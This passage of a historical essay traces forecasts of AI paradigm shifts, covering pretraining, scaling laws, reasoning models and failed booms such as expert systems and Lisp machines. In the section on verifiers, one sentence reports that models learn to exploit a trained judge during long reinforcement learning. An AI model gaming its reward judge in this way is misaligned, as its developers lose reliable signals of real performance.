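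Fine-tuning still required some labels and a separate copy of the model for each task. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, could attempt a task without either. To get a summary, the researchers gave it an article followed by "TL;DR:" and let it continue. The summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. GPT-3, in 2020, used much the same design with 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. A user could put a few examples of a new task into the text, a technique called prompting, and the model would often continue the pattern.

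The first demonstration of pretraining as a general method therefore dates to 2018, and the first convincing demonstration of prompting to 2020. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs*, Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024) searched 7,650 papers from ten conferences and found that the share mentioning language models rose from 35% in mid-2020 to 54% in late 2021 and 84% in late 2023. These figures date the change only roughly, because a paper can mention a model without building on one. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 language researchers, who often named pretrained models as the latest shift. One compared the rush to use BERT with what happened in vision after AlexNet. Most did not think prompting was a separate fundamental change. A reasonable range for the adoption of pretraining in language research is 2019 to 2021.

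To forecast all this, someone had to believe four separate things:

1. Predicting text well requires something like understanding.
2. Unlabelled data will teach a model more than labels will.
3. Error falls smoothly as models, data and compute grow.
4. One model will do tasks that nobody trained it for.

Several people wrote down one or two of these before 2018. No published text from before then is known to contain all four.

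### Does prediction require understanding?

In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked people to guess a text one letter at a time. In one trial the subject guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly. From a larger experiment he estimated that a letter of English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information for a reader who has seen the previous 100 letters. A letter would carry about 4.75 bits if all 26 letters and the space were equally likely. He wrote that readers do so much better than chance because anyone who speaks a language has "an enormous knowledge of the statistics of the language".

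Shannon was measuring English and made no forecast about machines. Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist in Florida, took the further step in 1999. He argued that a program that could predict text perfectly would win Turing's imitation game. Suppose it knows how likely people are to produce any given conversation. If the interrogator asks question Q, the program can work out the probability of each answer A:

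P(A | Q) = P(Q followed by A) / P(Q)

If a machine picks each answer with the probability that a person would give it, it replies just as people do, and the interrogator cannot tell the difference. Mahoney therefore proposed text compression as a test of artificial intelligence. He was right about the first claim nearly twenty years early. But his argument applies only to a perfect predictor and does not show how much a good but imperfect one can do.

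The AI theorist Marcus Hutter turned the idea into a contest in 2006, with a €50,000 fund for compressing 100 million bytes of Wikipedia. The contest rewarded an ability that large pretrained models later acquired, but its rules excluded such models by counting the size of the decompression program and limiting its running time. GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, 3,500 times the size of the file.

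Mahoney's own benchmark, a billion bytes of Wikipedia, also counts the decoder's size. Tommy He's *tufazip* (2026) reached second place in September 2026 with a transformer, but its starting weights had to fit into 4.33 megabytes, and it had to learn the rest while compressing the file. The result was 105 megabytes, or 0.84 bits per character. That is within Shannon's range, although Shannon's text had no capitals, punctuation or web markup.

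Some researchers still reject the first claim. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a very intelligent octopus that listens in on two people's messages and learns to imitate them. It has never been on land, so it does not know what the words refer to. They argued that language models are in the same position. Linguists and philosophers may never settle this, but a forecaster needed only the weaker claim that good prediction forces a model to pick up knowledge it can use elsewhere. Early evidence for that came in 2017, when OpenAI researchers trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether a review was favourable, though the researchers had given it no labels.

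### Labels or raw text?

In 2008, Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston trained one network on several language tasks at once. Most of the tasks, such as marking parts of speech, used labelled data. For one task without labels, they took passages from Wikipedia, replaced the middle word in some copies with a random one, and trained the network to prefer the originals. Training on this task improved the network's results on the labelled ones. They showed ten years before BERT that raw text could help, but they still expected to train the network on every task it would perform.

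Andrew Dai and Quoc Le of Google came closest to the eventual method. In 2015 they pretrained networks on unlabelled text, in one version by predicting the next word, and then fine-tuned them. When they pretrained on Amazon reviews, accuracy on a separate set of film reviews rose by about four percentage points, a gain they compared to adding a substantial amount of labelled data. Dai and Le had published most of the ULMFiT method three years before ULMFiT appeared, although Howard and Ruder later objected that the 2015 approach needed millions of documents on the same subject as the task.

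Yann LeCun made a more general argument at a conference in December 2016. He compared intelligence to a cake in which learning from unlabelled data is the bulk of the cake, learning from labels is the icing and learning from rewards is the cherry. He ranked them by how much information each provides. A reward provides a few bits at most, as Turing had also noticed, and a label provides perhaps ten to ten thousand. A system that predicts part of what it observes gets millions of bits from each example. LeCun was right about the direction, and for a good reason, but his main example was predicting video, and the method succeeded first with text.

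Of these texts, only Ruder's July 2018 essay gives a usable date. He thought it very likely that within a year language researchers would download whole pretrained models instead of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that each represent one word. He was right, and BERT came out three months later. He worked on such models himself and was writing after the first demonstrations, so he only had to judge whether the method would spread. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that researchers dropped "so many projects" when BERT appeared.

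### The scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data or its compute. In December 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, published measurements showing that error fell as a power of the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, speech and image tasks. In language modelling the exponent was about −0.07, so ten times the data cut the error by roughly 15%. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper.

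In the same year, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". By his later account, he argued that clever techniques matter much less than a few ingredients, such as compute, the amount and breadth of data, and an objective that keeps working as models grow. That would cover the third claim and perhaps part of the second. But a grader needs the 2017 text, and the memo is known mainly from Amodei's descriptions of it after he had turned out to be right.

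The best-known scaling law came from Jared Kaplan and colleagues in January 2020. They trained many language models of different sizes and found that loss (L) fell with compute (C) roughly as

L ∝ C^−0.05

provided that they chose the size of the model well. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, which is about a million. The authors noted that the trend had to flatten eventually, because no model can predict text perfectly. They also concluded that "big models may be more important than big data", and recommended spending most of any extra compute on size.

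That advice lasted two years. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with a separate term for the loss that no model can remove. With N weights and D tokens of training text, it is

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.690 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993. Most of the removable loss, 0.251, came from too little text. Hoffmann's group then trained Chinchilla, with a quarter as many weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute. The formula gives Chinchilla a lower loss, 1.690 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936, and it beat Gopher on most tests. The group recommended increasing model size and training data at the same rate.

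Neither formula has a term for the quality of the text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the published training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year. They found that better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. They used small training runs and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Even so, a forecast extrapolated from the 2020 curve would have left out the larger source of improvement.

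### What the 2026 loss record shows

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the losses of the company's base models, which have finished pretraining but none of the later stages, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The losses were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). This means the typical probability of the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. These losses are for OpenAI's own program code, so they can't be compared directly with the figures for Gopher and Chinchilla.

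In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. Under the 2020 formula, loss should fall by a steady percentage each year if compute grows at a steady rate, so the formula does not predict this acceleration. With the 2020 exponent, reducing loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times the compute, or an equal gain from better data and methods.

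Commentators disagree about the cause. The LessWrong writer gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) thinks OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, so two years of research progress arrived together. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the earlier industry-wide pause to cheaper ways of improving models and a shortage of chips. GPT-4 had used about 25,000 chips, and a run of 10^27 operations would have needed at least 200,000. The bend may also be partly an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects so. It also reports that OpenAI had little held-out text to test on and, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, changed how it divides text into tokens.

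Catching up seems the most likely explanation, because it accounts for both the flat years and the steep one. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, has since published the company's own curve, which also falls over time. He writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Loss is a poor guide to a model's specific capabilities. GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older, but it was far more capable because OpenAI had improved the later stages of training. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among publicly downloadable reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss has risen about half as fast as the capability of the best models. Yudkowsky said that nobody on Earth had predicted "which capabilities would fall where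 on this y-axis". The third claim was correct, but it was about loss, which few people outside the field care about.

### Tasks that nobody trained for

Few people seem to have expected the fourth claim to come true. In June 2018 Bryan McCann and colleagues at Salesforce rewrote ten language tasks as questions so that one network could do them all, but they trained it on labelled examples of each. GPT-2 was the first strong public sign that a model could learn tasks from ordinary text.

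GPT-3 also showed why the fourth claim does not follow from the third. A version with 13 billion weights got about half of two-digit addition and subtraction problems right, while the full model got nearly all of them right. Loss had fallen smoothly between the two sizes, and nobody could have told from the curve when arithmetic would start to work.

The people who knew most about language processing were often the most surprised by GPT-3. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, asked it logic questions to expose it as a "party trick" and had to admit to his group that he had failed. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried it on his former students' dissertation topics and thought he could reproduce five years of work in a month. Yejin Choi, who studies common sense in machines, found that about two-thirds of GPT-3's common-sense statements were good, compared with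 close to none of GPT-2's.

### The doubters and their reasons

When the transformer appeared in 2017, one of its inventors presented it to academics as a set of arbitrary decisions that happened to work. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University, who was there, told Quanta Magazine that the audience concluded it was "all just hacks". Thomas McCoy's research team decided that transformers were a "flash in the pan". Ray Mooney, who runs an AI laboratory in Texas, still thinks the transformer is the wrong model of how language works, but he had not realised that a wrong model could do amazing things with enough data.

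The psychologist Gary Marcus had a more developed objection. In a 2001 book he reviewed 21 neural networks that formed the past tense of English verbs. The best ones had built-in machinery for applying a rule to any word, and he concluded that networks needed such structure. His 2018 paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* listed ten concerns and argued that researchers would have to supplement deep learning with other techniques to reach general intelligence. *A reality check for AI hubris* (Axios, 2019) reported that some leading researchers thought deep learning had drawn effort away from approaches that AI would need to match even a child.

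Carla Zoe Cremer recorded the widest range of doubts about deep learning just before GPT-3. For *Deep limitations?* (2021), she interviewed 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020, including computer scientists, neuroscientists and philosophers, about what might stop deep learning from matching an average adult at the mental work that jobs require. They named 40 limitations. Most of the disagreement was about five questions: whether networks form abstract concepts, whether they generalise, whether they build causal models, whether planning will emerge from training in complex environments, and whether a system must act on the world to learn about it. Cremer chose people for the variety of their views, so her sample does not show how common each view was.

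One of her pessimists had a hunch that deep learning "isn't going anywhere", because it worked only with large amounts of labelled data and well-defined tasks. That was a fair description of AlexNet, but it was out of date by 2019, since ULMFiT, GPT and BERT had already shown how much a network could learn without labels. Another pessimist compared faith in further progress to religion. Some optimists thought that reasoning and planning might emerge from larger models. One suggested training on the public code on GitHub, and OpenAI released such a model in 2021.

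Many pessimists also thought that scaling was too inefficient to be a solution. They were right about the inefficiency, since an exponent of −0.05 means that each further 11% reduction in loss takes ten times as much compute. But they wrongly assumed that small reductions in loss would bring only small gains in ability, and that nobody would pay for them. As late as 27 March 2020, two months before OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, MIT Technology Review's *A debate between AI experts shows a battle over the technology's future* (2020) described AI as narrow and unable to adapt to changing environments.

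### Did insiders foresee it or make it happen?

The table gives lead times in calendar years. Adoption by most of the field came around 2021, a year after GPT-3.

| Text | What it got right | Years to 2018 | Years to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon, 1951 | Prediction draws on knowledge of a language | 67 | 69 |
| Mahoney, 1999 | Prediction requires understanding | 19 | 21 |
| Hutter Prize, 2006 | Prediction requires understanding | 12 | 14 |
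| Collobert and Weston, 2008 | Unlabelled text helps, one network for several tasks | 10 | 12 |
| Dai and Le, 2015 | Unlabelled text can stand in for labels, most of the method | 3 | 5 |
| LeCun's cake, 2016 | Unlabelled data teaches more than labels | 2 | 4 |
| Hestness and colleagues, 2017 | Error falls smoothly with data | 1 | 3 |
| Amodei's memo, 2017 | Scale matters most, by his own later account | 1 | 3 |
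| Ruder, 2018 | Direction and date | 0 | 2 |

OpenAI's staff both predicted the shift to larger models and built them. Amodei helped to lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and OpenAI published the 2020 scaling law four months before the GPT-3 paper. When its staff predicted that larger models would take over, they were partly announcing what they meant to build, which is the kind of self-fulfilling prediction that Iklé described. But they could not control how loss would respond to compute. If the curve had flattened at ten billion weights, GPT-3 would have been an expensive failure. They deserve more credit for foreseeing that the curve would not flatten there than for foreseeing that the field would follow once they had spent the money.

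Other insiders had similar evidence and drew a different conclusion. Sam Bowman, then at New York University, checked the results that teams submitted to a public leaderboard and noticed that more and more of them used old or simple ideas at a larger scale. He recalls that his colleagues generally assumed transformers would not get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs. He also says that the companies working on scale and the academics who studied language hardly talked to each other.

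Nearly all the important evidence was public. The evidence that unlabelled text can replace labels was available in 2015, and the evidence for smooth scaling in December 2017. GPT-2 gave the first sign that one model would attempt tasks nobody had trained it for. A careful reader could therefore have forecast fine-tuned language models up to three years before ULMFiT, but a model like GPT-3 only about 15 months before it appeared.

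At least one outsider came close. In *2019 News*, a summary of the year, Gwern wrote that "the theme of 2019 was scaling" and that scaling kept working well past the point where critics had said it would fail. Gwern also expected very large networks, trained on a wide variety of tasks, to learn new ones from few examples or none. Gwern revises old pages, so confirming the original wording would require an archived copy. If the wording is original, Gwern wrote it a few months before GPT-3, without access to OpenAI's unpublished results.

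## Reasoning models, 2017 to 2025

GPT-3 did the same amount of computation for each token however hard the question was, so when a user asked for an immediate answer, a hard problem got no more computation than an easy one. The shift scored here is the move to models trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long solution before answering. Forecasts of this shift are better dated than those of any earlier one.

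### How the training works

OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1, but described its training only in outline. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). DeepSeek took an ordinary pretrained model and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a simple program could check. The training repeated four steps.

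1. The model writes 16 separate solutions to a problem, each with the working first and the answer last.
2. A checker scores each solution. It compares a mathematical answer with the known one, or runs a program on test cases, and ignores the working.
3. The training program compares each score with the average of the 16.
4. It changes the weights so that solutions with above-average scores become more probable and the others less.

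Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right, and a right solution scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are, is 0.433. The training program then gives the solutions these values:

right: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73

wrong: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

If all 16 answers are wrong, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore works only on problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

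DeepSeek did not show this first model, R1-Zero, any worked solutions. Its solutions still grew longer during training, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches. At one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when reviewing its work. Late in training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a solution to 65,536 tokens, and the solutions' length and accuracy both jumped.

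This training raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. But R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek used some readable examples and further rounds of training to produce R1, which it released in January 2025.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024) had reported a similar jump on the same exam. The earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems (a table at the end of the post gives 9.3%), and o1 solved 74%. With 1,000 attempts at each problem and a separate scoring program to choose among them, o1 solved 93%. Its accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more computation at answer time. DeepSeek's comparison is cleaner because it used the same model before and after, whereas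 GPT-4o and o1 may differ in other ways.

The first demonstration therefore dates to September 2024. Google, xAI and Anthropic had all released reasoning models by the end of February 2025, so 2025 is a reasonable adoption date for the leading developers.

### What was public beforehand

AlphaGo started by imitating human players. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go without any human games. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) describes a later version of the method, AlphaZero. A network suggests moves and a search looks ahead from them, so the two together play better than the network alone. The program plays against itself this way, trains the network on the results, and repeats with the stronger network. This requires a way to tell who won each game, but no human examples.

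Jones used AlphaZero to study Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks, using about 500 hours on rented graphics cards, and varied how far each one searched before moving. For every tenfold increase in training compute, he could cut the compute used during play about fifteenfold without weakening the player. He had thought of play as needing much less computation than training, so he was surprised that one could easily replace the other. He reasoned that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them. Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws, suggested the experiment.

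Results in Hex, like Samuel's in checkers, were weak evidence about language. In October 2021, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI tried something similar with school arithmetic in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They trained a second model, a verifier, to estimate whether a solution was correct. GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the verifier picked the one it rated most likely to be correct. This improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Accuracy peaked at around 400 solutions and then fell, probably because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rated highly.

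In the same paper, Cobbe and colleagues gave a reason to expect that larger models alone would not be enough. Extrapolating from their results, they estimated that a model without a verifier would need 10^16 weights to solve 80% of these problems, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3. They called for methods that would improve faster with scale. Turing had argued similarly when he calculated how long sixty programmers would take.

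Accuracy also depended on writing out the working. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a smaller model to give only the answer, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Three months later, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a large model would write out its working if the prompt contained a few worked examples. With eight examples and no further training, Google's PaLM outperformed the combination of GPT-3 and a verifier on the same arithmetic problems.

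The closest precursor, *STaR*, appeared in March 2022. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning on thousands of questions, then fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to right answers. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the answer and asked for reasoning that led there. They repeated the process with the improved model. On a test of common sense, a model with six billion weights trained this way scored 72.5%, while one 30 times larger that had learned to answer directly scored 73.0%.

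Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that their method approximates reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They had published much of the mechanism two and a half years before o1. They also found its main requirement, a capable enough starting model, since GPT-2 was too weak to get the process started even on arithmetic.

OpenAI's next public step was less like DeepSeek's method. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to judge 800,000 solution steps, so that a verifier could learn to spot flawed reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. Their system solved 78% of a sample of competition problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain over checking only final answers at about 8%. DeepSeek still checked only final answers, because it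 had found that models learn to exploit a trained judge during long reinforcement learning. A reader who extrapolated from Lightman and colleagues' result would have expected reasoning models to need far more human labour than R1-Zero did.

### Kokotajlo's scenario

On 6 August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story about AI. He wrote each year as the most plausible continuation of the one before. In the story's 2025, "making models bigger is not what's cool anymore". Developers instead make models "run longer" before answering, and use reinforcement learning to train systems built around a large pretrained model.

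He was right about the direction, and his date was at most a few months late. He made the prediction three years and one month before o1. He was only partly right about the mechanism. He expected developers to train these systems on games, beginning with Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and betray each other. Developers instead used mathematics, programming and web research problems, as he told Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He also pictured "bureaucracies", in which several copies of a model pass work to one another. These resemble today's teams of AI agents more than they resemble o1, which wrote one long solution.

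The passage that best describes a reasoning model is in his forecast for 2024. In it, models write a "stream of consciousness" of notes to themselves, but even after fine-tuning they get distracted and end up producing gibberish. In September 2024, o1 showed that reinforcement learning could make such notes useful.

Kokotajlo's other forecasts were mixed. He foresaw that AI assistants would become useful in 2026 and that the United States would restrict chip exports to China, though he dated the restrictions two years too late. He wrongly predicted that the chip shortage would ease in 2024 and that propaganda and censorship by AI would divide the internet into separate political territories. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote "He got it all right" before listing exceptions, but Alexander wrote the AI 2027 forecast with him.

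It is also unclear how far the story counts as a forecast, because Kokotajlo gave no probabilities and wrote that he fully expected events to diverge from it quickly. He told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. Luck seems a fair explanation for the years but a poorer one for the direction, which he worked out by asking what people could do next with a model that predicts text.

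### Aschenbrenner's overhang

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) described the coming change much more exactly in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on where AI was heading, but he published it in June, only three months before o1. Its first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, estimates that GPT-4 could use only hundreds of tokens of reasoning before becoming incoherent. At 100 tokens a minute, that is like a person thinking for a few minutes, while millions of tokens would be like several months of work. He called the unused potential of longer reasoning a "test-time compute overhang".

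Aschenbrenner thought "a small amount of RL" (reinforcement learning) might be enough to teach a model to notice errors, make plans and search for solutions. He imagined such a model writing "hm, that doesn't look right", much like what DeepSeek later saw in R1-Zero. He also estimated from Jones's result that, if language behaved like Hex, using 10,000 times the compute at answer time might help as much as using about 1,000 times the compute in pretraining, roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

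He was right about the direction and the mechanism. By January 2025 DeepSeek was letting R1-Zero write up to 65,536 tokens, which is about 11 hours of thinking by his conversion. He gave no date for this step alone, but he expected models to work like remote colleagues by the end of 2027.

Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI, though he wrote that he relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) adds that he had founded an investment firm focused on human-level AI, so he had a financial reason for optimism. An outsider could have made much the same argument two years earlier from Jones's paper and STaR.

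### The Olympiad disagreement

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest of six problems for school students. In November 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the IMO by 2025. Christiano set out the terms early in 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more, which Christiano recorded as 16%.

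In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their reasoning models had achieved gold-level results on the International Math Olympiad. Some people disputed whether these results met the exact terms of the prediction market, but Christiano confirmed that it should resolve as yes. He explains in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that part of the confusion arose because the two men had at first talked about "the end of 2025" and only later about systems built before the contest.

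Neither system solved the sixth problem in 2025, so the event to which Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen that year. A DeepMind system had solved the sixth problem in 2024, but this did not count. Under Christiano's rule, the third problem was the hardest if it was combinatorics and the sixth was algebra. Both were true in 2024, and the system failed the third problem.

Yudkowsky had given the gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so he gained one bit of credit under their agreed scoring. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because the 92% probability he gave that outcome was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. Both men thought gold unlikely, and the prediction market did better than either of them. Soon after Christiano's post, one bettor there mentioned pushing its price down from 58% to 40%.

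They disagreed about an achievement, and neither forecast the method. Some commenters on Christiano's post expected specialised programs to do much of the work, because software could already solve many geometry problems and inequalities mechanically. The winning systems were language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English.

### A new method or more pretraining?

The first argument for calling reasoning models an extension of pretraining is that most of their knowledge comes from it. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 solutions each, or about 5.3 million solutions. At Turing's one binary digit per reward, the checker's verdicts came to less than 0.7 megabytes, so nearly everything R1-Zero knew about mathematics must have come from pretraining. Aschenbrenner similarly thought that models already had most of the raw ability and needed only a few extra skills to use it.

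OpenAI reported that the limits on scaling reinforcement learning "differ substantially" from those of pretraining. Pretraining needs ever more text, and Aschenbrenner feared that developers were running out of it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training material as it works on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek argued that this also removes a limit on performance, because a model that imitates human solutions has little chance of finding better ones.

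A third view is that the method came from earlier work outside pretraining. Van Doorn's *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (2024) is a discussion among users of the Lean proof checker on the day OpenAI announced o1. In it, Jason Rute found the method "very reminiscent" of existing systems that proved formal theorems by combining search with reinforcement learning.

The choice of definition makes a large difference to the lead times.

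| What counts as the shift | First demonstration | Kokotajlo's lead time | Aschenbrenner's lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training language models to reason at length | o1, September 2024 | 3 years 1 month | 3 months |
| Spending extra compute on a language model's answers | Cobbe and colleagues, October 2021 | 2 months | None |
| Nothing new since pretraining | GPT-3, 2020 | None | None |

The definition in the first row is the most useful, because it identifies what developers changed in 2024 and 2025. They kept pretraining and added a stage to the existing method, whereas deep learning had replaced hand-designed features. The shift was also easier to foresee than deep learning, because by 2021 pretrained language models and reinforcement learning with search had each worked well on their own. According to Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research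 Team*, combining the two had been a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories. If so, many of the people best placed to build reasoning models already expected the field to move that way, though few published a date.

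## Forecast shifts that did not arrive, and how accurate such forecasts are

Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner look farsighted partly because the shift they predicted happened. Equally qualified people have predicted shifts that never came, and some of them persuaded companies and governments to spend hundreds of millions of dollars. A false alarm is a forecast of a shift that did not arrive or did not displace the existing method.

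### Expert systems as a business

In the early 1980s, many people expected companies to build much of their software from rules that captured expert knowledge. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who did most to promote these expert systems, thought a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a highly skilled professional. Thomas Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes a founder who recalled new companies forming "at the rate of what seemed like one a week".

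Their best evidence was XCON, a system at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers ordered DEC's VAX computers in many combinations of parts, and someone had to turn each order into a complete, working configuration. DEC had tried and failed to write an ordinary program for this before John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon did it with 480 rules. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy and was saving about $25 million a year. DEC claimed more than $40 million, but that figure included savings from a related system.

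XCON's rules needed constant maintenance. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or more than eight a day. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Even at $200,000 each, they would have cost under $12 million a year, less than half the lower estimate of XCON's savings. So XCON probably paid for itself, but few companies had enough orders to justify such a staff.

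Forecasts of the market assumed that many companies would follow DEC. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, found projections from 1986 that put the AI market in 1990 at anything from $2 billion to $12 billion. Actual revenue was around $400 million, so the lowest projection was five times too high and the highest thirty times. Another projection had sales of expert systems rising from $74 million in 1985 to $800 million in 1990, which would have taken growth of 61% a year. (One standard textbook puts the AI industry at billions of dollars in 1988, but it also counts robots, vision systems and specialised hardware.)

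People in the expert systems industry were slow to notice that it was in trouble. "The Expert System Market in 1989 and in 1990" (1990), in the trade newsletter *Expert Systems Strategies*, described the market as in its best shape for three years. In July 1990 the *Wall Street Journal* reported slow growth and big cutbacks.

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, followed up individual expert systems. Companies had abandoned most of them or let them fall into disuse between 1987 and 1992, while about a third were thriving. The usual causes were managerial. Users did not accept a system, its developers left, or the company's priorities changed. Few systems had failed for technical or economic reasons. Phillips adds that many vendors wrote their products in Lisp, a programming language popular with AI researchers that few corporate programmers knew, so customers could not easily connect the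 products to their own databases.

Forecasts about expert systems were partly right. Rule-based programs survived as "business logic" and in network security, but forecasters expected them to work in far more places and underestimated how many rules a real job would need.

### McDermott's worst case

Some insiders had warned of trouble. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) complained of "unrealistic expectations about the state of the art". Two years earlier, Drew McDermott of Yale, who had no part in XCON, had described a worst case to a conference panel. He imagined that within five years DARPA's self-driving vehicles would fail, Japan's big computing project would come to nothing, every startup would collapse and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. Some people were already calling such a collapse an "AI winter".

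Much of McDermott's scenario happened. DARPA gave up its flagship vehicle project at the end of 1987, and attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 until about 1999. He was wrong about some details, since several startups survived and Japan's government later funded another computing programme. He also called the scenario unlikely, so it was a warning more than a forecast. But he correctly identified disappointed expectations as the cause, and his timing was off by only a few years.

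### Lisp machines

Lisp programs were large, and Lisp labels each piece of data with its type, which slowed the programs down on ordinary computers. By 1974 MIT researchers had a prototype computer designed to run Lisp efficiently. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) started selling such machines in the early 1980s. LMI sold about a dozen in its first year at $100,000 each. By 1986 Lisp machines were a $200 million market, and Symbolics had 58% of it.

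The founders of LMI and Symbolics and their investors bet that Lisp machines would change the whole computer industry. LMI raised $40 million and filed for bankruptcy in 1987. Symbolics raised more than $70 million and filed for bankruptcy in 1993. Texas Instruments, which had sold $42 million of Lisp machines in a single contract in 1985, dropped its line in 1991.

Phillips blames poor management for part of this, but it was also hard to keep special chips ahead of ordinary ones. If ordinary chips double in speed every 18 months, a special chip twice as fast loses its lead in 18 months, and one ten times as fast loses it in about five years. To stay ahead, its maker has to improve just as quickly on a much smaller budget. Between 1981 and 1987 the price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000, but by then an ordinary workstation with similar specifications cost about half as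 much. By 1999 a standard DEC processor could imitate a Symbolics machine in software at about the speed of Symbolics' own chips.

Graphics chips faced the same economic problem as Lisp machine processors but survived because video game players paid for each new generation. The Lisp machines' windows, mouse and hypertext manual outlasted their processors and later became normal on ordinary computers.

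### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year plan to build a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry paid for the work, and a new institute called ICOT carried it out from 1982. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* states that logical inference from stored knowledge would be the core function of future computers, and that the institute would combine logic programming with parallel processing.

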